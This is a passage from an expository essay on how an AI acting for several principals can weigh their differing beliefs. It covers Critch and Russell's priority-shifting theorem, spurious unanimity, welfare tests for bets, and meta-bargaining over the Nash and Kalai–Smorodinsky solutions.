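Here P₁ is the probability that Alice's prior gives to everything the AI has observed, assuming the actions it took, and P₂ is the same for Bob. The AI's own actions don't count as evidence for either of them. The AI must therefore do two things:

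1. It uses each principal's own beliefs, updated on what it has observed, to judge how good an action is for that principal.
2. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal gave to those observations. This is called priority shifting.

Under the first requirement, the AI uses each principal's own beliefs to calculate what an option is worth to that principal, rather than averaging the principals' beliefs. If Alice thinks a bakery has an 80% chance of delivering on time and Bob thinks it has a 30% chance, the AI uses 80% to calculate an order's value to Alice and 30% to calculate its value to Bob.

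The remaining step in the proof uses Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. A plan that is best overall must also be best from every point it might reach, so we can find it by starting at the last step and working backwards. The principle doesn't constrain what the AI does after observations that both principals thought impossible, because its actions there don't affect either principal's expected utility.

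If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights keep their original ratio. The AI then maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, which is Harsanyi's formula. The ratio also stays the same if the principals' disagreements don't affect their predictions of what the AI will observe.

Critch mentions that the coin can also be interpreted as a moral question that the AI can answer by observing the world. Either the world works as Alice believes and the AI ought to pursue her goals, or it works as Bob believes and the AI ought to pursue his. Critch admits that this link between facts and values is fictional, but suggests that people who balance several outlooks this way may feel as though they are discovering moral answers.

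### How quickly the weights change

Suppose the robot will divide a series of cakes. Alice thinks that each has a 90% chance of being red, Bob thinks that each has a 90% chance of being green, and both think that the colours are independent. With equal starting weights, the robot proceeds as follows:

| Colours seen so far | Odds, Alice to Bob | Weight on Alice | Latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9:1 | 0.900 | All to Alice |
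| Red, red | 81:1 | 0.988 | All to Alice |
| Red, green | 1:1 | 0.500 | Split |

Each red cake multiplies the odds by 9 and each green cake divides them by 9, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of red and green cakes. Alice expects 27 from the first cake. She expects 27.9 from the second, because she sees an 81% chance that both cakes are red and an 18% chance of one of each colour. She expects 29.2 from the third. Bob's expectations are the same, because each is confident that the cakes' colours will support their own beliefs.

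A principal's weight can differ from its share of the benefits. After one red cake, Bob still has 10% of the weight but gets none of the cake. Weights can also change without affecting the decision. If there were only one cake and half of it were worth 28 instead of 20, the robot would split it whatever its colour. Splitting would score 28, while giving Alice the whole cake would score only 27, even with a weight of 0.9 on her.

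Principals can lose weight more slowly if they give some probability to each other's views. Suppose Alice gives a 10% chance to Bob's theory of the cakes and Bob gives a 10% chance to hers. One red cake then moves the odds only to about 4.6:1, and no number of red cakes can move them beyond 9:1. If an event happens that a principal considered impossible, that principal's weight falls to zero permanently.

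The winner's prediction can still be wrong. If 60% of the cakes are red, both predictions are badly wrong, but Alice's is closer. After 60 red and 40 green cakes, the odds in her favour are 9²⁰ to 1, and Bob has effectively no influence.

Blume and Easley (2006) found the same pattern in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, they studied Pareto-optimal allocations in an economy where consumers hold different beliefs, and showed that consumers' beliefs and patience alone determine whether their consumption eventually vanishes.

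QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through a version in which two equally patient people share one unit of a good each period. Each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, so their share equals their current weight. In 10,000 simulated histories, each person's beliefs were right half the time, so neither had an accurate model of the whole process. After 100 periods, the person whose beliefs were closer to the truth had 92% of the good on average.

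### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem determines how the weights change but not their starting values. As *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* points out, the principals still have to bargain over those.

To apply a bargaining solution, we calculate each principal's expected utility from every plan, using that principal's own beliefs. For one cake, five plans form the corners of the Pareto frontier:

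| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The feasible set is symmetric, so if the disagreement point gives both principals the same utility, any rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must pick (27, 27). The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all do, and so does an equally weighted sum. The starting weights don't have to be equal, because any weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same plan.

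The bet can also make an agreement possible. If each of them could get 25 without the other, neither would accept an even split worth 20, but both would accept 27. Critch wants Pareto optimality mainly for this reason. He told Filan that an AI that misses improvements risks leaving some principal worse off than under its best alternative, so that cooperation fails needlessly. However, he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation, and *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that the case for Pareto improvements is weaker when people's beliefs differ.

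Weights alone don't always identify a single plan. Suppose Alice would get nothing without an agreement, while Bob has an alternative worth 23 to him. The Nash solution is then (22.5, 28), halfway between the third and fourth plans in the table. Both plans score the same at the corresponding weight on Alice, 2/11, so the robot also needs an instruction to toss a fair coin between them at the outset. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests slightly modifying the principals' utilities so that the frontier is curved and each point has its own weights.

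If the problem isn't symmetric, the rules also differ on who should benefit from a bet. Suppose firms A and B will divide their AI's time after an election. A thinks the incumbent has a 60% chance of winning, while B thinks the chance is 40%, and the result doesn't affect how useful the time is to either firm. The firms have their usual utility functions, and both get nothing without an agreement.

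| Rule | A, ignoring the election | A, with the bet | B, ignoring the election | B, with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.624 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.618 | 0.644 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.500 | 0.583 |

Under the Nash solution, A gets 87% of the time if the incumbent wins and 36% otherwise, and B receives the whole expected benefit of the bet. Near the solution, for each level of A's expected utility, the bet lets the AI give B about 8% more than it could without the bet. This has the same effect as changing the scale of B's utility, which does not affect the Nash solution. Under equal weights, A expects to lose from the bet and would prefer the AI not to look at the election result.

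The developers must therefore apply the bargaining solution to plans that include the bets. If they calculated the Nash weights without accounting for the election and then let the AI shift those weights, A's expected utility would fall from 0.667 to 0.611.

In a market, the starting weights come from what people own. In QuantEcon's example, one of two people has a random future income, and the other is more optimistic about it. The optimist's demand raises the price of claims on that income, so the first person starts with 59% of the total wealth. Principals who contribute assets to a shared AI could set their weights this way, but each principal's weight would then depend on what the others believe that principal's assets will be worth.

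### A test in a simulated world

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) implemented the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulated grid that an agent moves across. The first principal wanted the agent to reach squares labelled 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach squares labelled 2 and believed that it had a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction on each move. The agent could always see its position. Desai and colleagues approximated its policy using 331 different divisions of weight between the principals, then ran the policy in two worlds.

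In the world without slips, the agent first headed for a goal labelled 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's relative weight, because that principal had given it a probability of 1 and the second only 0.8. Eight successes in a row multiply this weight by 1.25⁸, or about 6. In the ninth frame, the agent turned and went to a goal labelled 1. In the slippery world, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to a goal labelled 2.

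Desai and colleagues also investigated when the losing principal would notice that it was losing. At each point on the two paths, they estimated the reward this principal would expect by averaging 100 simulations of the world it believed in. In the world without slips, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal's expectations collapsed after the first slip. A principal may want to withdraw at that point, so the AI can carry out the bet only if the principals have committed to it or remain willing to honour it.

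The agent behaved as the theorem requires in these runs, but they involved one small grid and artificial principals with fixed beliefs. NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the reviewers' comments. One reviewer wanted tests in an environment where the agent can't see everything. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards. Two of the reviewers questioned whether principals could state their beliefs precisely enough.

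The cake example shows that principals can gain by misreporting their beliefs, although a reviewer also thought that they would have an interest in submitting accurate models, which would eliminate cheating. If Alice claims to be only 50% sure of red, and the starting weights are equal, a green cake moves the odds only to 5:9. The robot then splits it instead of giving it all to Bob, while a red cake still goes entirely to Alice. Her expected utility rises from 27 to 29 by her true beliefs, and Bob's falls to 18 by his. Alice can still gain by misreporting if the starting weights are recalculated from the reports. Under the Nash solution, she can expect 28.5 if both would get nothing without an agreement.

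*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* had already listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems. The model also leaves out principals who keep some control over the AI after they create it. Critch told Filan that real people, unlike the principals in the model, change their beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new. He said that by late 2020 the work had attracted interest from scattered individuals but no sustained research programme.

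Some later work with Russell deals with learning what the principals want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people but is initially unsure of their payoffs. In one of its games, people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose an option that is worse for them, which reduces the incentive to do so. A 2020 follow-up with the same main title presents an impossibility result for learning from several people who demonstrate their preferences strategically.

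## Deciding whether the AI should settle the principals' bets

Alice and Bob both want their robot to bet on the colour of the cake, but only because they have made conflicting predictions about it. If the robot splits the cake evenly instead, it rejects a plan they both prefer, so anyone who objects to the bet also has to object to the Pareto principle.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to dying, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths (about 83%). Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. Both therefore want to fight, although one of them will die and their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's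 agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, though they don't argue that society should stop it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some hope that the trade and technology it brings will end the old way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people want it, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not base its decision on their agreement.

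He argues that anyone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons for ranking one option above another. A bare preference is not a reason, because it may express only a taste or overlook important consequences, so the judge has to look at the reasons behind the preferences. In the duel these reasons conflict, since each man wants to fight because he expects the other to die. Their agreement therefore doesn't commit an observer to either option.

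Such agreements are easy to construct. Mongin shows that if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order, there are infinitely many plans on which they spuriously agree. His proof assumes that events can be divided as finely as we like. An AI that can choose among a huge number of plans will probably have many such bets available.

However, Mongin distinguishes the principle that a unanimous decision should take effect from the one about unanimous preferences. He thinks spurious agreement poses a problem for the principle about decisions without refuting it. So a robot that infers from Alice's and Bob's beliefs that they would like to bet has a weaker justification than one whose owners have signed a contract to bet.

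### The impossibility results

The AI could avoid taking sides if it had beliefs and values of its own that represented the principals fairly. But if the principals disagree about probabilities, this conflicts with the Pareto principle. The conflict is between two conditions:

- The AI has one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and it ranks plans by their expected utility.
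- The AI respects unanimity in the same sense as in Harsanyi's theorem, so it follows one principal's preference whenever the others are indifferent.

The cake shows why. Suppose the robot can throw away any cake that it doesn't hand out.

1. Alice is indifferent between half a cake and a lottery that gives her a whole cake with an agreed probability of 2/3, because 2/3 × 30 = 20. If Bob gets nothing either way, he is indifferent too, so the robot must also be indifferent.
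2. Now let the colour of the cake decide the lottery, so that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and nothing if it is green. She expects 27, so she prefers this to half a cake, and Bob still gets nothing. The robot must share her preference, so its own probability for red must be above 2/3.
3. If we repeat the argument with Bob and a green cake, the robot's probability for green must also be above 2/3. The two probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

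The robot can respect Alice's and Bob's wishes about their own cakes only by using each person's beliefs for that person's cake. Mongin proved a general version in 1995. If the AI has to follow only those preferences that every principal holds strictly, it can satisfy both conditions, but only by adopting one principal's probabilities or one principal's utilities, which is a form of dictatorship. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had reached a similar conclusion in 1979 about rules that combine the principals' beliefs separately from their values and must work for every possible set of preferences.

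According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility results by giving up the Pareto principle. Priority shifting gives up the other condition. After a red cake, the robot counts Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's, so its own utility for an outcome depends on the colour. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, notes that Mongin showed in 1998 that the Pareto principle is achievable if the group's utility can depend on the state of the world. Such a robot is coherent, because it follows a best policy in the imaginary coin-toss problem in Critch and Russell's proof. The impossibility results therefore don't settle whether it should bet, and the case against betting has to rest on spurious unanimity.

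### Respecting agreement about known odds

Gilboa and colleagues keep the AI's single set of beliefs and weaken the Pareto principle. They call a plan a lottery if all principals agree on the probability of each possible result. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries. If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI must be too.

They prove that the condition holds exactly when the AI's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Surprisingly, the condition constrains the AI's beliefs too. Suppose all the principals give an event a probability of 50% but the AI gives it 60%. The principals are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen, but the AI isn't, which violates the condition. Further conditions are needed to make all the weights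 positive. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) uses stronger axioms to derive a single rule, which averages the beliefs and adds up the utilities after rescaling them to the same range.

In the cake example, this rule gives Alice and Bob equal weights, and the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. The robot can still learn which of them predicts better. If it starts with the average of their beliefs and sees one red cake, Alice's theory gets nine times the weight of Bob's in its predictions, and its probability that the next cake will be red rises from 50% to 82%. Priority shifting produces the same 9:1 ratio, but here the ratio affects only the robot's predictions, not how much it cares about each owner. The robot could use the better forecast to help both owners, for example by ordering icing that suits a red cake.

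Averaging works badly when the principals have private evidence. In a version of one of Mongin's examples, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Alice and Bob each draw a white ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other would also have to have drawn white. An AI that averages their beliefs also arrives at 10%. But an AI that knows how the draws worked can infer from their answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

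*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted Pareto condition can require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. It adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. An AI should therefore pool its principals' information before it averages anything.

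### Testing a deal against shared beliefs

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* takes a different approach, which doesn't require the AI to have beliefs of its own. A change passes its test if two conditions hold:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it if they all believed it. Nobody has to actually believe it.

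The test allows many deals between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30% and is willing to put up the $1 million for half of the profit. They would both still want the deal if they agreed on any probability above one sixth, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

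The cake bet fails because no shared belief about the probability of red can justify it to both Alice and Bob. Alice prefers the bet to an even split only if that probability is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The robot therefore loses its Pareto argument for betting, but this doesn't make the even split better, because both of them still prefer the bet given their own beliefs.

An outsider can also exploit people who accept changes that fail the test. In the cake example, the robot's operator could keep a slice for itself, whatever the cake's colour, and give the rest to whoever predicted the colour correctly. Alice and Bob would both prefer this to an even split if the rest was worth more than 22.2 to the winner, since 0.9 × 22.2 is about 20.

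*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a test that can count against a bet. It starts with a true story about two economists who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure he was right, and they agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever was right.

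Under this belief-neutral test, a planner considers each party's beliefs and every weighted average of them. An outcome is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one belief to another. If the planner adds up utilities, it can also reject an outcome when a single alternative has a higher total under every one of these beliefs.

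The cake bet fails on both counts. Its total utility is 30 whatever the colour, while an even split gives 40. The bet also fails when utilities aren't added together. If the robot adopts Alice's belief, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob, but a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise splits it evenly is worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. A similar improvement exists for every average of their beliefs.

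The bet is inefficient because Alice and Bob are risk-averse. If half a cake were worth 15 to each of them, the total would be 30 with or without the bet, and the bet would be efficient under the belief-neutral test. It would still not be an improvement under the no-betting test.

The result of the no-betting test depends on which possibilities the AI includes. Suppose the robot's plan also says that if the cake is blue, it will buy a second one and give each owner a whole cake. Alice and Bob are certain that the cake won't be blue, but if both believed it would be, both would prefer the plan to an even split. So the whole plan passes, including the bet on red and green. The belief-neutral test avoids this problem because every average of their beliefs also gives blue a probability of zero. But *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* defends considering a wider range of beliefs on the grounds that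 once we know someone is wrong, everyone might be.

The belief-neutral test leaves some cases undecided. If one of the economists had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, cutting it open could have been worthwhile by his beliefs and wasteful by the other's. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on this test and studies which belief a planner should choose if it worries that everyone's beliefs are distorted.

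### Keeping the Pareto principle

Sprumont prefers to keep the Pareto principle, because the probabilities inferred from people's choices may not be predictions. He cites an example discussed by Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, in which a man's wife is gravely ill. The man may think that she will probably die but bet as if he thought it unlikely, because money would mean little to him without her. An AI that inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he expects her to live. When inferred probabilities partly reflect values, two people whose probabilities differ needn't be making a mistake. Sprumont agrees that the Pareto principle is problematic when people actually disagree about what is likely, as Alice and Bob do.

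Sprumont's belief-weighted Nash rule sets each principal's utility for its worst outcome to zero, calculates each principal's expected utility from its own beliefs, and multiplies the results. Each factor can have its own exponent, which may depend on the principals' beliefs but not on their utilities. Sprumont proves that rules of this form are the only ones that satisfy three axioms: continuity, the group preferring a plan if every member does, and the ranking of two plans staying the same if a new outcome becomes available that each principal likes at least as much as its original worst outcome. By the third axiom, the robot's choice between the bet and the even split can't depend on whether someone might deliver a second cake.

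With equal exponents, the bet scores 27 × 27 = 729 and the even split scores 400, so the robot bets. The four approaches treat the cake as follows:

| Approach | Beliefs it uses | Result for the cake bet |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged beliefs, equal weights | One average belief | The robot splits the cake |
| No-betting Pareto | Any belief both could share | The bet is not an improvement on an even split |
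| Belief-neutral test | Each principal's belief and every average | The bet is inefficient |
| Belief-weighted Nash, equal exponents | Each principal's own | The robot bets |

### When one principal keeps losing

Even if betting is acceptable in principle, priority shifting can quickly leave one principal with almost no influence. Suppose the disagreement is milder: Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, so after ten red cakes in a row her weight is about 58 times his. The robot would then give Bob no cake until the ninth green cake in a row, when it would give him half.

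A principal can gain a large advantage by luck, without having better judgement. If each cake is equally likely to be red or green, Alice and Bob are equally wrong. After 100 cakes, there is still a 37% chance that one colour is ahead by ten or more, which gives Alice or Bob an advantage of at least 58 to 1.

The loser then has a reason to break the agreement, and the possibility of a breach can remove the benefit of betting. Suppose Alice and Bob are 90% sure again, and Bob can force an even split after seeing the colour. If the cake is red, he forces the split and Alice gets 20. If it is green, he lets the bet stand and she gets nothing. Alice expects 18 by her own beliefs, so she would rather split the cake from the start. A state that hosts a shared AI's data centre may be in Bob's position, because it can threaten to switch the system off.

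Priority shifting gives principals a reason to understate their confidence, and averaging gives them a reason to overstate it. In the bakery example, Alice's 80% and Bob's 30% average to 55%. If Alice wants the robot to place an order, she can claim to be certain that the bakery will deliver on time, which raises the average to 65%. Her claim is risky if the robot learns from its observations, because she would lose all influence over its predictions if the cake came late. The no-betting test is less vulnerable to such claims because the AI can check whether some shared belief would justify a deal without knowing what anyone believes, so misreporting beliefs can't make a pure bet pass.

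### Ways to make betting safer

The principals can begin by sharing their evidence. If Alice and Bob tell each other their estimates in the urn example, each can work out that the other also drew white, and the disagreement with the AI disappears. Mongin expects more complicated cases to take several rounds. Sharing may also make a bet unattractive, since neither wants to bet on a single cake unless they are more than two thirds sure of its colour. But someone who expects to win has a reason to keep evidence secret, unless they get a better starting weight in return.

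A contract can also limit how far the weights shift. If it capped the odds at 9 to 1, then after his ten losses Bob would get half of the fourth green cake in a row, instead of waiting for the ninth.

Another option is to guarantee each principal at least what it could get by leaving. Suppose leaving is worth 15 to either owner, even after they have seen the colour, and three eighths of a cake is worth 15 and five eighths is worth 22.5. The robot could give five eighths to whoever predicted the colour correctly and three eighths to the other. Alice and Bob would each expect 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.75. This is much less than the 27 they expect from the full bet but more than they would get from an even split, and the loser has nothing to gain by leaving. Limits like these reduce what the principals expect to gain, but that is not much of a loss if spurious unanimity carries no weight.

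The best argument for settling the bets is that the principals have knowingly agreed to them. Critch and Russell suggest that making a contract's bets explicit may help. Developers could show each principal what it would receive if its predictions turned out badly, and ask it to accept those results before the AI starts work. Without such consent, an AI should probably use what it learns to improve its forecasts, but not to change how much priority it gives each principal.

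Consent is a weaker justification for a bet when the principal stakes something that belongs to others. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* finds the case for restricting bets strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. A government that shares an AI with another state is in a similar position. However confident its officials are in their forecast, its citizens will lose their share of the AI's benefits if the forecast is wrong.

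## Agreeing on a rule, and what experiments show

Firms A and B can understand every bargaining solution and still disagree about which one their AI should use. If both get nothing without an agreement, A gets 75% of the machine time under an equally weighted sum, 67% under Nash, and 62% under Kalai–Smorodinsky or the egalitarian rule. A prefers the rules in that order and B in the reverse order, so when they argue over the rule, they are still arguing over how to divide the machine time.

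The firms could toss a coin between their favourite rules. A toss between the sum and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A an expected utility of 0.684 and B 0.559. This is slightly wasteful, because giving A 68.4% of the time outright would leave B with 0.562. A bigger problem is that the result depends on which rules the firms may nominate, since A will nominate a rule that gives it everything if it can.

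### Proposing rules and narrowing the options

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, treats the choice of rule as a game between two parties:

1. Each party proposes a bargaining solution and demands the utility that this solution gives it.
2. All outcomes that give either party more than it demanded drop out of the feasible set.
3. Each party applies its solution to the remaining outcomes and makes a new demand, and so on.

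Suppose A proposes Nash and B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky. A demands a utility of 0.667 and B demands 0.618, but no outcome gives them both what they demand. The next table shows how the two proposals develop.

| Round | A's share under A's proposal (Nash) | A's share under B's proposal (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.661 |

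B's proposal approaches A's, and A never has to change its proposal. Removing outcomes that the Nash solution did not select never changes the one it selects, but it does change each party's best outcome, on which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends. B's first demand is further below its original maximum than A's is, so the first round of cuts lowers B's maximum by more than A's.

Van Damme allows only solutions that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity (a party never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse). He proves that, among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium proposal in every bargaining problem. He also shows that a much weaker axiom can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's theorem.

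The restrictions on what the parties may propose are very important. They exclude the equally weighted sum, A's favourite, because it is not scale invariant. If A could propose it while B proposed Nash, the procedure would stall, because removing outcomes that neither rule selected would change neither rule's choice. A would keep demanding 0.75 and B would keep demanding 0.577. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designs a different game that still supports Nash while allowing every bargaining solution and any number of parties.

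Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can violate Pareto optimality. For example, if each firm proposes the rule that favours the other, A demands only 0.618 and B only 0.577. These demands are compatible, so the procedure stops and leaves nearly 5% of the machine time unused. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusion about Nash and has better properties.

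Other procedures favour other rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only Kalai–Smorodinsky remains optimal in van Damme's sense. Chun's version can also violate Pareto optimality, but the paper gives a repaired version that supports the same rule. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure differently, so that only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium.

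Small changes to a bargaining procedure can change which solution it produces. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, study a negotiation in which two parties state claims and can either revise them or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result is the Nash solution if the rules allow no revisions, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they allow every revision.

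Firm A could also cite Peitler (2023), who requires a bargaining solution to choose as a single rational agent with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences would. If such an agent considers two options equally good, it considers a random choice between them equally good too. Neither Nash nor Kalai–Smorodinsky meets this requirement. Peitler shows that the requirement, together with other standard axioms, leads to relative utilitarianism, which gives A 75% of the time. Peitler also describes a game whose equilibrium produces this result.

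Firms that know where each procedure leads will therefore argue about the procedure instead. They may agree more easily if they choose a rule for many future decisions, because neither can be sure which rule will favour it each time. But B already knows it is risk-averse, and that will matter whenever the firms divide machine time.

### Reducing the dispute in stages

The firms can also accept what their proposals have in common and bargain over the rest. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) resolve conflicts between proposed solutions by raising the disagreement point in stages until it reaches the Pareto frontier.

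Suppose each stage guarantees each firm the lower of the two utilities it would get under the proposed rules. If A proposes Nash and B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky, the guarantees are 0.618 for A and 0.577 for B. From this new disagreement point, both rules give A about 0.643 of the time, so one stage nearly settles the dispute.

This method fails if A proposes the equally weighted sum and B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky. The sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it gives A 0.75 and B 0.5 at every stage. B's guarantee never rises above 0.5, while A's rises as Kalai–Smorodinsky adjusts to each new disagreement point. A's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky goes from 0.618 to 0.686, then to 0.718, and approaches 0.75. A therefore gains by proposing a rule that doesn't respond to the negotiations.

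In *The Averaging Mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) justifies another method by step-by-step bargaining. If each step moved the disagreement point to the average of the two proposals, and the proposals were the sum and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the point would be (0.684, 0.559) after one step. Only A's share between 0.684 and 0.688 would remain in dispute. But averaging encourages extreme proposals. If A proposed a rule that gives it all of the time, it would be sure of at least 81%.

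*A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) describes a procedure that starts from the parties' different ideas of fairness and looks for concessions both can accept. When the parties hold two mirror-image ideas of equality, the procedure produces the Nash solution, which could therefore serve as a compromise even between parties who would not have proposed it.

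### Nash as a focal point

A focal point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station, even if neither likes it there. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to bargaining in the 1950s. A bargaining rule could also be focal if each party expects the others to settle on it.

Johannes Treutlein argues for the Nash solution in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He considers agents so far apart that they can never communicate. Each cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose, so all of them must arrive at the same compromise independently. Treutlein argues that they are more likely to find a simple rule with plausible axioms, such as Nash's rule of maximising the product of gains. Several models of negotiation also lead to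 the Nash solution, while he finds less support of this kind for Kalai–Smorodinsky. His Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on Kalai–Smorodinsky.

He acknowledges that the Nash solution may be more prominent partly because it came first and has a famous name. He also describes the link between finding plausible axioms and expecting others to find them as a judgement of psychological plausibility, with no formal analysis behind it.

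Treutlein finds Terje Lensberg's multilateral stability especially appealing among the alternative axioms for the Nash solution. It requires that if we fix some parties' results and let the others renegotiate, the others get the same results as before. The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment of the parties.

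Suppose A and B share the system with a third firm, C, that is risk-neutral like A. Under Nash, A and C each get 40% of the time and B gets 20%. If C keeps its 40% and A and B apply Nash to the remaining 60%, their shares don't change. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A and C each start with 41% and B with 17%. If C's share is fixed and A and B apply the rule again, A drops to 36% and B rises to 22%. B therefore has a reason to reopen the agreement with A, even though nothing about the firms has changed.

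Treutlein also objects to how Kalai–Smorodinsky treats parties with the same goal. In his example, two of three parties have identical utility functions, and the three must divide one unit of surplus between the shared goal and the third party's goal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to each goal, while Nash gives two thirds to the shared one. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is right to count both supporters. But this also rewards firm A for creating subsidiaries, so developers can rely on the Nash solution only if they know which principals are independent.

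Principals who can talk to each other need a focal point less than Treutlein's agents do, but a well-known rule that predates the dispute is still harder to suspect of favouring one side. The Nash solution may be focal for game theorists, but most people have never heard of it.

### Refusing some unfair offers

If the parties can't agree on a rule, each still has to decide what to do when the other demands more than seems fair. Yudkowsky proposes refusing such demands just often enough that the other party gains nothing by making them.

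Let f be the utility that the other side would get from a fair agreement, u the utility it demands, and d its disagreement utility. If we accept with probability p, it expects pu + (1 − p)d. This is less than f if

p < (f − d)/(u − d)

Suppose two parties divide $10 and get nothing if they don't agree. Each party's utility equals the money it receives, and we think $5 each is fair.

| Other side's demand | Accept with a probability just below | Other side expects just below | We expect just below |
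|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.833 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 0.625 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 0.556 | $5 | $0.56 |

If the other side could get $2 elsewhere, a refusal would hurt it less, so we would have to accept the $6 demand with a probability below 3/4.

The policy doesn't require the parties to share an idea of fairness, but they lose less by disagreeing when their rules are closer. Suppose A sincerely considers the Nash solution fair and demands 0.667, while B thinks A should get the 0.618 that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it. B accepts with a probability just below 0.618/0.667, or about 93%, so the talks fail about 7% of the time. If A instead demanded the 0.75 it gets from the equally weighted sum, they would fail about 18% of the time.

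The calculation must use utilities, not shares. Suppose B demands half of the machine time, and A thinks B's fair share is the third that B gets under the Nash solution. B's utility would be 0.707 instead of 0.577, so A should accept with a probability just below 0.816. Comparing shares would give only 0.667, and A would refuse nearly twice as often as necessary.

This creates two practical difficulties. The refusing party has to know the other's utility function and alternatives, which the other may misreport. The refusal must also be final, because if the parties could try again, a greedy demand would risk little more than a delay. Yudkowsky's policy therefore suits an AI that can commit to a random draw and prove that it will respect the result.

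### AI systems with different welfare functions

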